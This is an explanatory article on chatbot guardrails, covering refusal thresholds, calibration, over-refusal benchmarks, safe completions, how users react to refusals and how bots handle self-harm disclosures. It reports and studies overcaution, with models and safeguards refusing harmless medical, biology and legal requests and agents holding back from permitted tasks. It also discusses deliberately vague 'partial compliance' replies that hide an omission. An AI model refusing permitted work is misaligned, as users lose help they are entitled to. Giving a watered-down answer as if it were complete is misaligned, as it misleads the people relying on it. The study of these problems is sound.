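Researchers use the term over-refusal for withholding a permitted answer. The opposite error is giving a forbidden one. Designers can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, so they have to decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one unsafe answer.

### What a threshold can change

A detector gives some allowed requests the same score as some restricted ones. For example, "What should I do with £5,000?" may come from a customer who wants a share tip, while "Can I hold £5,000 of shares in a savings account?" is only about how the account works. If both score 0.4, a threshold below 0.4 flags both and one above 0.4 flags neither.

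Suppose a bot receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are restricted. Its detector has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 5% of allowed requests. It catches 190 of the restricted requests and flags 490 of the 9,800 allowed ones, so 72% of its 680 flags are wrong. This happens because allowed requests are 49 times as common as restricted ones, and it can happen even when the detector's AUROC is 0.99.

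The table shows the same detector at other thresholds, assuming that the scores for each kind of request follow a bell curve of the same width. The last two columns give the weighted total of all errors, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as either 1 or 20.

| Setting | Caught | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss is 1 | Cost if a miss is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 198 | 2 | 1,643 | 1,645 | 1,683 |
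| Strict | 190 | 10 | 490 | 500 | 690 |
| Moderate | 180 | 20 | 219 | 239 | 619 |
| Lenient | 140 | 60 | 28 | 88 | 1,228 |
| No detector | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 4,000 |

If the two errors are equally bad, the strict setting is worse than having no detector. It prevents 190 misses and causes 490 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss is at least 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

Moving the threshold never reduces both errors, because it leaves the ranking of requests unchanged. To reduce both, the designer needs a detector that ranks requests better, perhaps by also using the earlier conversation to identify which customer wants a tip.

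A language model that declines requests itself has no threshold to adjust, but training it to be more cautious has a similar effect. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Newer models usually refused fewer harmless requests than their predecessors. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

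### The cost-based threshold

Let p be the probability that a request is out-of-domain, C_refuse the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Refusing is a mistake only if the request is allowed, and answering is a mistake only if it isn't. The expected costs are therefore:

expected cost of refusing = (1 − p) × C_refuse

expected cost of answering = p × C_miss

The bot should refuse when answering has the higher expected cost:

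p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_refuse

p × (C_refuse + C_miss) > C_refuse

p > C_refuse ÷ (C_refuse + C_miss)

If refusing a harmless request is as bad as answering a harmful one, the bot should refuse when the probability of harm is above 0.5. If answering a harmful request is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048. The bot should then refuse a request that has a 94% chance of being harmless, which may seem absurd to the customer who made it.

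Only the relative harm of the two errors matters, but designers rarely know it. The bank could ask its staff how many customers they would turn away to prevent one share tip. Benchmark scores such as OffTopicEval's also weight the two errors, but those weights may not match the harm each error does to an operator.

The rule also assumes that every miss is equally bad, that correct decisions do no harm, and that the bot must either refuse or answer in full. A response between refusal and a full answer can make a false alarm much less harmful. For example, Anthropic passed requests flagged by Claude Fable 5's safeguards to an older model, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes its view that this is far better for the user than an outright refusal. If such a response made a false alarm a tenth as harmful, the threshold would fall from 0.048 to 0.005, and the designer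 could flag many more requests.

### Calibrated probabilities

The rule works only if the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of requests that score 0.1 are out-of-domain, and likewise for every other score. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration, because halving every score would make calibrated probabilities wrong but leave the AUROC unchanged.

To check calibration, a designer can label a sample of real messages, group them by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its messages that are out of domain. A threshold of 0.048 requires a large sample, because the designer must distinguish a 2% risk from a 6% one. Among 100 messages, the difference is between 2 restricted requests and 6, which could easily be chance.

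A detector can also lose its calibration when it moves to a live bot. The off-topic detector from Singapore's Government Technology Agency was well calibrated on invented pairs, but about half of those were off-topic. If a detector was calibrated on such data and only 2% of live messages are restricted, its scores will be too high. The designer can correct them using odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p):

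corrected odds = odds from the score × odds of a restricted request on the live bot ÷ odds in the calibration data

A score of 0.8 gives odds of 4. The odds that a request is restricted are 200 ÷ 9,800, or 0.0204, in live traffic and 1 in the calibration data. Multiplying 4 by 0.0204 gives corrected odds of 0.082, so the request has a 7.5% chance of being restricted. By the same calculation, a cost-based threshold of 0.048 corresponds to a raw score of 0.71. A designer who applied 0.048 to the raw scores would refuse requests with as little as a one-in-a-thousand chance of being restricted.

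This correction assumes that real customers differ from the invented ones only in how often they make restricted requests. If real customers also ask harder questions, the designer has to recalibrate on real messages.

### Several detectors together

Many systems run several checks and block a request if any of them flags it. Suppose two detectors each have a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. The pair misses a restricted request only if both detectors miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But an allowed request has to pass both, which happens only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. The table shows the results of this rule and two others on the same 10,000 messages.

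| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95% | 5% | 10 | 490 |
| Block if either of two flags | 99.75% | 9.75% | 0 or 1 | 956 |
| Block if both flag | 90.25% | 0.25% | 19 or 20 | 24 or 25 |
| Block if two of three flag | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1 or 2 | 71 |

Majority voting reduces both errors because each detector adds new information, but real detectors often make the same mistakes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, gave several models harmless prompts that look dangerous and found that GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused. Requiring both models to agree before refusing would therefore remove only about a quarter of Claude's false alarms on these prompts, not the 95% shown in the table.

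Cui and colleagues used a majority vote of three language models to remove harmful prompts from their test. Against expert labels, the vote accepted 96% of safe prompts and wrongly accepted 16% of harmful ones. Even a fairly weak filter like this can produce a mostly safe set when most candidates are already safe. For example, if 100 of 1,000 candidates were harmful, the vote would accept 16 of them and 864 safe ones, so 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be harmful.

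### Tests of over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first widely used test of over-refusal. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts, usually made by changing a few words, so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 38% of the safe questions outright and partly refused another 21.6%. One of the questions it refused came from a person who wanted a can of coke. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were too sensitive to particular words, much as CASPR's filter was to "James Bond". Adding a system prompt with instructions to be safe raised Mistral 7B's refusals of safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6%, but also reduced its unsafe answers.

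OR-Bench is far larger, with 80,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful requests in ten categories, including violence and privacy, then rewrite each one as several harmless requests that models might still refuse. They also made a hard set of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

These two tests mainly measure whether a model wrongly treats a harmless request as one for help with violence, crime or abuse. FalseReject has 44 categories, which also include medical, financial and legal advice. One language model wrote prompts meant to look dangerous, and another judged whether they were dangerous. The team kept a prompt only if at least one of four other models refused it, and people checked the 1,100 prompts in the final test. The table shows how often some of the models refused harmless prompts in each test.

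| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.6% | 23.1% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.2% | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.2% | 5.3% | 42.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2% | 0.7% | 18.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's over-refusal rate ranges from 8.5% to 58.1% depending on the test, so a model's rate means little without the name of the test. These figures don't estimate how often real customers get refused, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause refusals.

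FalseReject also includes 15,000 training examples. Adding some of them to Llama 3 8B's training raised the share of harmless prompts that got a useful answer from 57% to 99% on FalseReject and from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench's hard set. Safety on four sets of harmful prompts stayed the same or improved slightly. However, a partial answer that leaves out anything dangerous counts as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts. The training examples teach this kind of reply, so a model can score well without getting better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones.

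*ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) searches for over-refusals automatically. Its program takes an existing prompt, changes it by adding an alarming word or a new setting, and tries it on a model. A judge model scores the result, and the program builds on the changes that worked best. Only 7% of the prompts it generated were harmless and still refused. The team then collected 1,855 prompts that at least three of five models had refused, and ten models, including those five, refused 63.6% of them on average. This rate is higher largely because the prompts were chosen for having been refused. Nearly a fifth of the collected prompts concern physical or mental health, but no category is specifically legal or financial.

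The same team asked 20 volunteers to judge a sample of prompts from OR-Bench's hard set, and the volunteers considered about half of the prompts harmful. One was a request for ways to express controversial opinions online "while avoiding detection". This result is compatible with the estimate that 1.8% of the full set is harmful. That would be 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts, and selecting prompts that several models refuse would concentrate the harmful ones in the hard set. The volunteers may also have been stricter than the experts. Either way, some of the refusals that OR-Bench counts as over-refusal may be justified.

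Later tests are designed to use more realistic questions. The instructions for *SSP-Bench* (2026) specify casual questions, mostly of 8 to 15 words, without explanations such as "for my thesis". *CLINIC* (2025) covers healthcare but still relies on alarming words, with requests about drugs that "kill cancer cells" or the definition of a lethal dose of morphine. A model that passes may still refuse a plainly worded question about how much ibuprofen an adult can take in a day.

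### Current models and their safeguards

On their own, current chat models rarely refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model refused 0% of harmless requests and responded safely to 94.67% of harmful ones. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, it refused 0.34% of harmless requests and responded safely to 99.53% of harmful ones. If 200 of 10,000 requests were harmful, adding the prompt would prevent about 10 unsafe responses and cause about 33 refusals of harmless requests.

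Low refusal rates are reassuring only if the model also refuses when it should. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in 1,600 sampled answers to medical questions, though some of the questions were potentially hazardous. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) found the opposite problem in models that carry out tasks. They held back in 28.1% of cases where they should have gone ahead, but went ahead in only 1.0% of cases where they should have stopped.

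Anthropic ran its tests without the classifiers that protect the public version, and those classifiers can cause far more false alarms than the model does. In the same system card, the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests without a system prompt. But *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the public version and found that it refused 17.4% of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams and 20% of questions about research abstracts. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% on either set. The question sets differ from Anthropic's, but many of the refusals came back as empty responses, which suggests that a separate safeguard blocked them.

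Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still activate more often than Opus 5's. Outside researchers would need to test the complete product to measure the improvement. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology requests, notes that companies compete on low false-refusal rates without any shared evidence for scientific tasks.

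### Who gets the false alarms

An average can hide large differences between users. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never needed the older model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Someone who used Fable 5 to plan holidays might never have noticed its safeguards, while a biology student might have found it useless.

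People who name their own illness can be worse off than those who describe it vaguely. Adiniaev and colleagues found that Fable 5's safeguard diverted most ordinary questions about cancer. Okonkwo and colleagues gave the model lists of symptoms from patients with rare diseases and asked for likely diagnoses. It refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, and still refused 1,011 of those when they removed the clinical role from the prompt.

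In this second run, it refused 99.7% of cases from a collection dominated by severe inherited disorders of childhood, but only 48.8% from another collection. (The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they add up to the 1,011 refusals in the second run.) The cases it answered from the other collection mostly involved adult-onset autoimmune diseases. A parent asking about a baby's metabolic disorder would probably have received less help than an adult with lupus.

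Refusal rates also vary by language, though the gap seems small in newer models. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o gave no refusals in English, 6 in 400 answers (1.5%) in Swahili and 8 in 400 (2%) in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Explaining a legitimate purpose to get a better answer can make a refusal more likely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that four small open models refused harmless requests more often when the user claimed a legal-professional purpose. The effect was much stronger in French than in German.

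A threshold can also cause more false alarms for some dialects than for others. Suppose a bank's training examples are mostly in standard English, but a tenth of its customers write in dialect. A detector that looks for unfamiliar wording might accept 97% of allowed messages in standard English but only 77% of those in dialect. It would still meet an overall target of 95%, even though its false alarm rate would be 23% for dialect and 3% for standard English, a nearly eightfold difference. The bank would notice this only if it measured the groups separately.

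The harm a refusal does depends on what the user loses. On the licensing-exam questions, Fable 5 got 96.6% right when it answered, and all three other models correctly answered most of the questions it missed or refused. Most of the refusals therefore withheld an answer that was probably right. None of the refused requests that Okonkwo and colleagues logged showed signs of going to another model, so the users would have been left without an answer. Exam questions can't show whether real patients would then look elsewhere, see a doctor or give up. Researchers would have to follow people after a refusal to find out.

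### Strict, permissive and separate thresholds

The argument for a strict setting is that an unsafe answer can do permanent harm. A customer who gets a needless refusal can rephrase the question or phone the bank, but somebody who takes a dangerous dose may not recover. People who want a forbidden answer can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past a detector, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time. Anthropic similarly chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cybersecurity tasks, and the company accepts that it will block some harmless requests while it improves its classifiers.

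Supporters of permissive settings argue that C_miss should include only the extra harm that the bot's answer causes. If the maximum dose is printed on the packet, refusing to repeat it protects almost nobody. They can also point out that a bad answer may lead to a lawsuit or a news story, whereas a customer who gets a needless refusal usually just leaves. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to refuse too much.

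Both arguments are stronger for some subjects than others, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each subject. The penalties below are invented, with a false alarm counting as 1.

| Request | Cost of a miss | Refuse if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Python script | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Betting tip | 5 | 0.17 |
| Share tip | 20 | 0.048 |
| Dose of a prescription medicine | 100 | 0.010 |

If the bank used a single threshold of 0.048, it would turn away customers whose messages only slightly resembled a programming request, but at 0.5 it would answer many messages that were probably requests for share tips.

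Separate thresholds can fail when a message might belong to more than one subject. Suppose a customer asks, "Is it worth a flutter on Tesco this week?" The detector gives a 4% chance that this is a request for a share tip and a 15% chance that it is a request for a betting tip. Neither probability reaches its threshold, so the chatbot would answer. But the expected loss from answering is 0.04 × 20 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.55, while the expected loss from refusing is 0.81, the chance that the message is allowed. The chatbot should therefore refuse, which it would do if it added up the expected losses across subjects.

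The designer also needs enough examples of each subject to calibrate its threshold. If only 20 of 10,000 messages ask for betting tips, even labelling every message gives the designer just 20 examples to estimate how often the detector misses such requests. Until more arrive, using the share-tip threshold for betting tips too may be safer.

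## What the bot says after a request is flagged

A detector only determines whether the bot should withhold its normal answer. The bot still has to reply, and much of the harm or annoyance depends on what it says.

### Seven replies to one question

Suppose an online pharmacy has a chatbot for orders and deliveries that must not give medical advice. A customer types, "I take blood thinners. Can I have ibuprofen for this headache?" The detector correctly flags the question, and the bot could reply in any of these ways:

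| Type of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |
| Change of subject | "I'd rather not talk about that. Have you seen any good films lately?" |
| Statement of limits | "I can't advise on medicines here. I can help with orders and deliveries." |
| Clarifying question | "Are you thinking of taking ibuprofen now, or asking in general?" |
| General information | "Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in people who take blood thinners." |
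| Referral | "Please ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take ibuprofen." |
| Transfer to a person | "I'm connecting you to our duty pharmacist, who can see this chat." |

The fixed refusal is the easiest reply to write and check, but it doesn't warn the customer, who may then take the tablet. Changing the subject is worse, because she can't tell whether the bot has refused or misunderstood. That reply suits a socialbot better, since many of its users only want to chat. The statement of limits at least lets her know to stop asking this bot, which is usually all the user needs for a request like the Python script.

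A clarifying question helps when the detector is unsure, or when the bot would reply differently to a customer who is about to take a tablet. The question also leads the customer to expect an answer, so the bot shouldn't ask for details of her prescription if it will refuse anyway.

The general information does answer her question, because she has just said that she takes blood thinners. A pharmacy that forbids its bot to say even this sentence withholds a safety warning. The referral contains a hint of the same warning, but is less useful late at night if she doesn't know which pharmacies are open. A transfer gets her an answer that fits her case if a pharmacist is on duty. A bank's bot could transfer the question about shares to an adviser, but it would have nobody suitable for the one about ibuprofen.

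A designer can also combine these replies. In one sentence, a bot can say what it can't answer, give a relevant fact and refer the user to someone who can help: "I can't tell you whether it's safe for you, but ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in people who take blood thinners, so please speak to a pharmacist first."

### Grading the risk of a medical reply

The right combination depends partly on how serious the problem is. A bot can safely say more about a sprained ankle than about chest pain. Abercrombie and Rieser (2022), in *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI*, adapted a scheme from the World Economic Forum that grades the user's question and the bot's reply together:

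| Seriousness of the question | No information | General information | Recommendation | Treatment or diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not serious | 0 | I | I | II |
| Serious | 0 | I | II | III |
| Critical | 0 | II | III | IV |

A developer chooses the highest level the bot may reach. A general assistant might stop at level I, while a specialist medical bot might go up to level II. If the ibuprofen question counts as serious, a bot limited to level I could mention the risk of bleeding but couldn't recommend another painkiller.

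The grade reflects how far a reply goes, not whether it is correct. "Ibuprofen is fine with blood thinners" is false and dangerous, but as a general statement it would probably get the same grade as a correct warning against combining them. Level 0 is also misleading in an emergency. "I don't know. I'm not a doctor" counts as level 0 even if the user is having a heart attack. Abercrombie and Rieser recognise this problem and suggest that developers may want a bot to give information in critical cases.

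The test of the scheme used 1,417 question titles from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people put medical questions to professionals, and 1,500 titles from other forums. It also used the top-rated human replies, along with the responses to the medical questions from Alexa and from DialoGPT, the model that Alquist used for unscripted remarks. A nurse practitioner in the Scottish health service labelled everything, and three crowdworkers labelled each item in a subset. The table shows the crowdworkers' agreement with the nurse, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

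| Task | Individual workers | Three workers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a medical question | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Grading its seriousness | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Recognising a medical reply | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Grading how far the reply goes | 0.32 | 0.79 |

Combining three opinions helped with every task, but the combined labels were still unreliable on seriousness. With only one expert, the study can't measure how often two professionals would disagree about the same question. Some of the gap between the crowdworkers and the expert may therefore not be the crowdworkers' fault.

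A classifier based on BERT had similar trouble. It recognised medical questions with a recall of 97%, but it never labelled a question serious or critical. Of the 90 serious or critical cases in the tests, it labelled 89 not serious and one not medical. One of the critical questions was from someone who felt they "might faint at any moment". The classifier's overall accuracy was still about 87%, because only 6% of the test cases were serious or critical.

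These errors would defeat the limit on risk. A bot restricted to level I may give recommendations when a question isn't serious, so if the classifier mistakes a critical question for a non-serious one, the bot may give a recommendation that is actually level III. A cautious designer could treat every medical question as at least serious, which would rule out recommendations but still allow general information. Newer models should do better than BERT, since the ones Reis and colleagues tested adjusted their advice to the urgency of the case.

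### Safe completions

Developers used to train language models either to answer a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed this for GPT-5. The paper compares two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent, although the danger lay in the details themselves.

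Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that briefly explains itself and offers alternatives. It then practises on more requests, and other models score each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for compliance with OpenAI's safety policy:

reward = helpfulness × safety

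A reply can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers a good alternative. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General answer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| General answer with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

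The bare refusal scores low, so the model learns to offer something more useful. But the reply in the last row scores highest, so a small violation can raise the score if it makes the reply helpful enough. Giving every violation a score of zero would prevent this, but training would then no longer favor mild violations over severe ones.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. People who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged pairs of replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour:

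| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Small model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

A larger test used about 9,000 prompts and a language model as the grader. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and by 10 points on plainly malicious ones. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On biology prompts, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The results for the small models were more mixed, because safe completions made the model slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

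The gains in helpfulness depend partly on how helpfulness is scored. On malicious requests, the small model's score rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. A flat refusal scores 1, general safety education scores 2 and suitable alternatives score 3, so a model can gain a point or two just by refusing more constructively. Such refusals may be a real improvement for a curious user, but they still don't give instructions to someone who wanted help with a crime.

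The tests covered wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data, but not medical, legal or financial advice. Safe completions seem well suited to requests for such advice, since a bot can explain what an index fund is without recommending one. But OpenAI trains the model on its own policy, so a pharmacy still has to put its rule against medical advice in the system prompt and test whether the model gives general information or refuses outright.

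Some later work keeps the refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, describes a method that steers the model towards explaining its refusal and offering safer alternatives. This would suit an operator who wants the bot's limits to be obvious to users.

### How people react to refusals

Experiments on users' reactions mostly support giving more than a bare refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways language models decline requests, cites a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues. People in that study found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or redirected them.

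In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 Americans to judge eight replies each and to imagine a motive for every question. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. Four of the replies were full answers. The others were a direct refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, and "partial compliance", which meant a general answer without usable details.

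Participants liked full answers best, even when their imagined motive was malicious. Every other reply lowered their ratings for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the bot again. A direct refusal lowered them most, and partial compliance lowered them less than half as much. Giving a reason and offering related information fell in between, with giving a reason doing slightly better. Whether a reply matched the participant's expectations explained much more of the variation than the motive did.

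Zheng and colleagues tested nine language models and found that they rarely used partial compliance. This may be partly because the models that developers use to score replies during training often ranked it last. All nine came out before GPT-5 and its safe completions.

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, with no sign that anything is missing. People may have rated it favourably partly because they didn't realise that the bot had refused. For the customer with the headache, a vague paragraph about common painkillers could be more dangerous than a refusal, because she might take the lack of a warning as permission. A further experiment could add "I've left out advice about your own case" to half of these replies and measure how far the ratings fell.

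In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied repeated refusals by showing 599 Americans 18 questions each, with a mix of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. Those participants saw either two or four refusals, with no reason or a short one, such as that the AI had found conflicting information. The table shows average satisfaction with the refusals on a scale from 1 to 5.

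| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two refusals | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the smaller gain with four refusals could be due to chance. The gain may have been smaller because people lost patience, or because the reasons sounded hollow when repeated. People who saw four refusals got each of two stock reasons twice. A bot that gave a specific reason each time might do better.

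Even the best of these scores is low. The published differences imply averages of roughly 3.8 for true answers and 3.0 for false ones, so people were much happier with a false answer than with a refusal. They did rate the false answers as less accurate. People rated the refusing AI's other answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused, so refusing did not make it seem more careful.

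These refusals were for lack of knowledge, and people may react differently to "I'm not allowed to advise on medicines". Still, the result is a reason not to choose replies by satisfaction alone. The pharmacy's customer would probably rate the bot higher if it wrongly told her that ibuprofen was fine than if it refused.

### Lessons from abusive users

Satisfaction matters less when the user is abusive. Chirpy Cardinal's team estimated that more than 10% of its conversations contained profanity and openly offensive language. The team tested different responses in real conversations, mainly measuring whether the user made another offensive remark.

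According to the Stanford AI Lab, politely declining and then changing the subject ("I'd rather not talk about that. So, who's your favorite musician?") reduced repeat offences by up to 53% compared with replies that didn't change the subject. Adding the user's name to such a reply reduced them by about another 6%. Empathetic replies reduced them by 3%, asking "Why would you say that?" increased them by 3%, and confronting the user had no significant effect. The lab's account doesn't include the number of conversations, so it is hard to know how reliable the smaller differences are.

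Most of this doesn't carry over to restricted questions. Changing the subject works if it gets an abusive user to stop, but the customer with the headache would still not know whether to take the tablet. Asking why may also work differently, because an insult needs no follow-up, while the answers to "Is this for you, and have you taken any yet?" would help a pharmacist decide what to do.

The advice to offer another topic or activity seems useful more widely, particularly for a socialbot that must decline a harmless but forbidden subject such as politics. A task bot can offer a service it provides. The team also warns that polite avoidance can reinforce stereotypes about how women should respond to abuse, since most voice assistants have a female voice by default.

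### Telling the user that help is unavailable

An operator may have good reasons to limit its bot, but users usually can't see the instructions that set those limits. A user who gets a vague reply may keep rephrasing the question or conclude that nobody can answer it.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's guidelines for its models, Askell and Carlsmith write that the model should follow restrictive instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. They give the example of an airline that forbids its bot to discuss the weather, perhaps because customers might treat its remarks as a forecast of delays. If a customer asks about the weather, the bot should say that it can't discuss it.

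More generally, the model should by default always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. The operator cannot switch this off. Nor can it stop the model from referring people to emergency services or giving basic safety information when somebody's life is at risk. The pharmacy's bot should therefore respond to a message about crushing chest pain even if its instructions mention only orders and deliveries. (A person at risk of suicide needs a more careful reply than a phone number.)

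Askell and Carlsmith also object to a model giving a watered-down answer while implying that it is the model's best. This rules out the form of partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues tested. A general answer is acceptable if the model makes clear that it is holding something back.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company intends its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the document separates a small set of hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from a larger set of defaults. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe completion. A pharmacy's ban on medical advice is an ordinary developer instruction, so the model should generally follow it.

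The Model Spec has also moved towards greater openness about limits. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company adopted safe completion as its refusal style in September 2025 to make replies more helpful and transparent about safety boundaries. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

One argument for leaving out the reason is that a detailed explanation can show a persistent user how to reword a request to get past the detector, which matters more for weapons than for share tips. Anthropic's guidelines allow this, since the model must say that it isn't helping but doesn't have to say why. For most restricted subjects, giving the reason wouldn't help anyone evade the detector, and "I can't recommend shares, but an independent adviser can" is more useful than "I can't answer that", which might mean that the question has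 no answer.

A model that follows these guidelines can't help the user if a separate guardrail blocks its reply and leaves the response empty, as seems to have happened with Claude Fable 5. Some task bots reply "Sorry, I didn't understand" to anything they can't handle. This is untrue if the detector has correctly recognised a medical question, and it prompts the customer to ask again. The pharmacy should write a separate message for each restricted subject and show it whenever the guardrail blocks an answer. For medicines, it could be as short as "I can't advise on medicines here, but any pharmacist can, and if this is an emergency, call an ambulance."

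## Self-harm and the danger of a bare refusal

Suppose a customer tells the bank's chatbot, "I can't keep up with this loan. My family would be better off without me." The first sentence is about an ordinary banking problem, but the second may mean that the customer is thinking of suicide. A bot that only explains how to reschedule the loan ignores the danger, and one that replies "I can only help with accounts and cards" turns the customer away.

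Refusing a request on most restricted subjects, such as share tips, is fairly safe, even if it annoys people. But a person in a suicidal crisis who gets a refusal may not ask anyone else for help. Answering can be just as dangerous if the person wants to know how to harm themselves. Detection is also harder, because the system has to recognise a state of mind as well as a subject, and people often reveal distress while talking about something else.

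Users may also tell a chatbot things they have told nobody. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants talking to a computer-generated interviewer were less afraid to disclose personal matters if they believed it was fully automated than if they believed a person was controlling it.

### Six kinds of message

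A detector for self-harm has to distinguish at least six kinds of message, which need different replies.

| Kind of message | Example | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Request for means | A user asks how to hurt themselves | Withhold the details, ask whether they are safe and offer a crisis line |
| Disclosure of intent | "I'm going to end my life tonight." | Urge them to call emergency services or a crisis line now, and to get somebody to stay with them |
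| Indirect hint | "My family would be better off without me." | Ask what they mean, and whether they are thinking of suicide |
| Worry about someone else | "I'm worried my friend is suicidal." | Explain how to raise it with the friend and where to get help |
| Factual or literary question | "Why does Hamlet think about death so much?" | Answer the question |
| Figure of speech | "This traffic is killing me." | Talk about the traffic |

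A word list might flag the remark about traffic and miss the one about the family, which contains no alarming word. Language models also have more trouble with hints. In a study that Peart and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

Questions about means of self-harm are also difficult because the bot can't check who is asking. A novelist, a nurse and a person in danger could all ask the same question. The bot can still help the novelist write about a character's grief without giving details that would endanger someone else.

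Self-harm and suicide also differ from each other. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) defines self-harm as deliberately injuring oneself without intending to die, often to relieve emotional pain, and suicidal ideation as thoughts of wanting to die, whether passive or with a plan. Someone who injures themselves to cope may feel misunderstood if the bot assumes they want to die.

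### From fixed replies to graded risk

In an early study, Miner, Milstein and colleagues (2016) tested how four phone assistants, Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice and Microsoft's Cortana, responded to statements about several kinds of crisis. Siri and Google Now responded to a statement of suicidal intent with a helpline. S Voice recognised the statement as worrying but gave no helpline, and Cortana didn't recognise it. None of the four gave a helpline to a user who said they were depressed. *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (2018) described Siri's replies to sadness as generic and sometimes flippant, and noted that Siri failed to understand more detailed accounts of stress.

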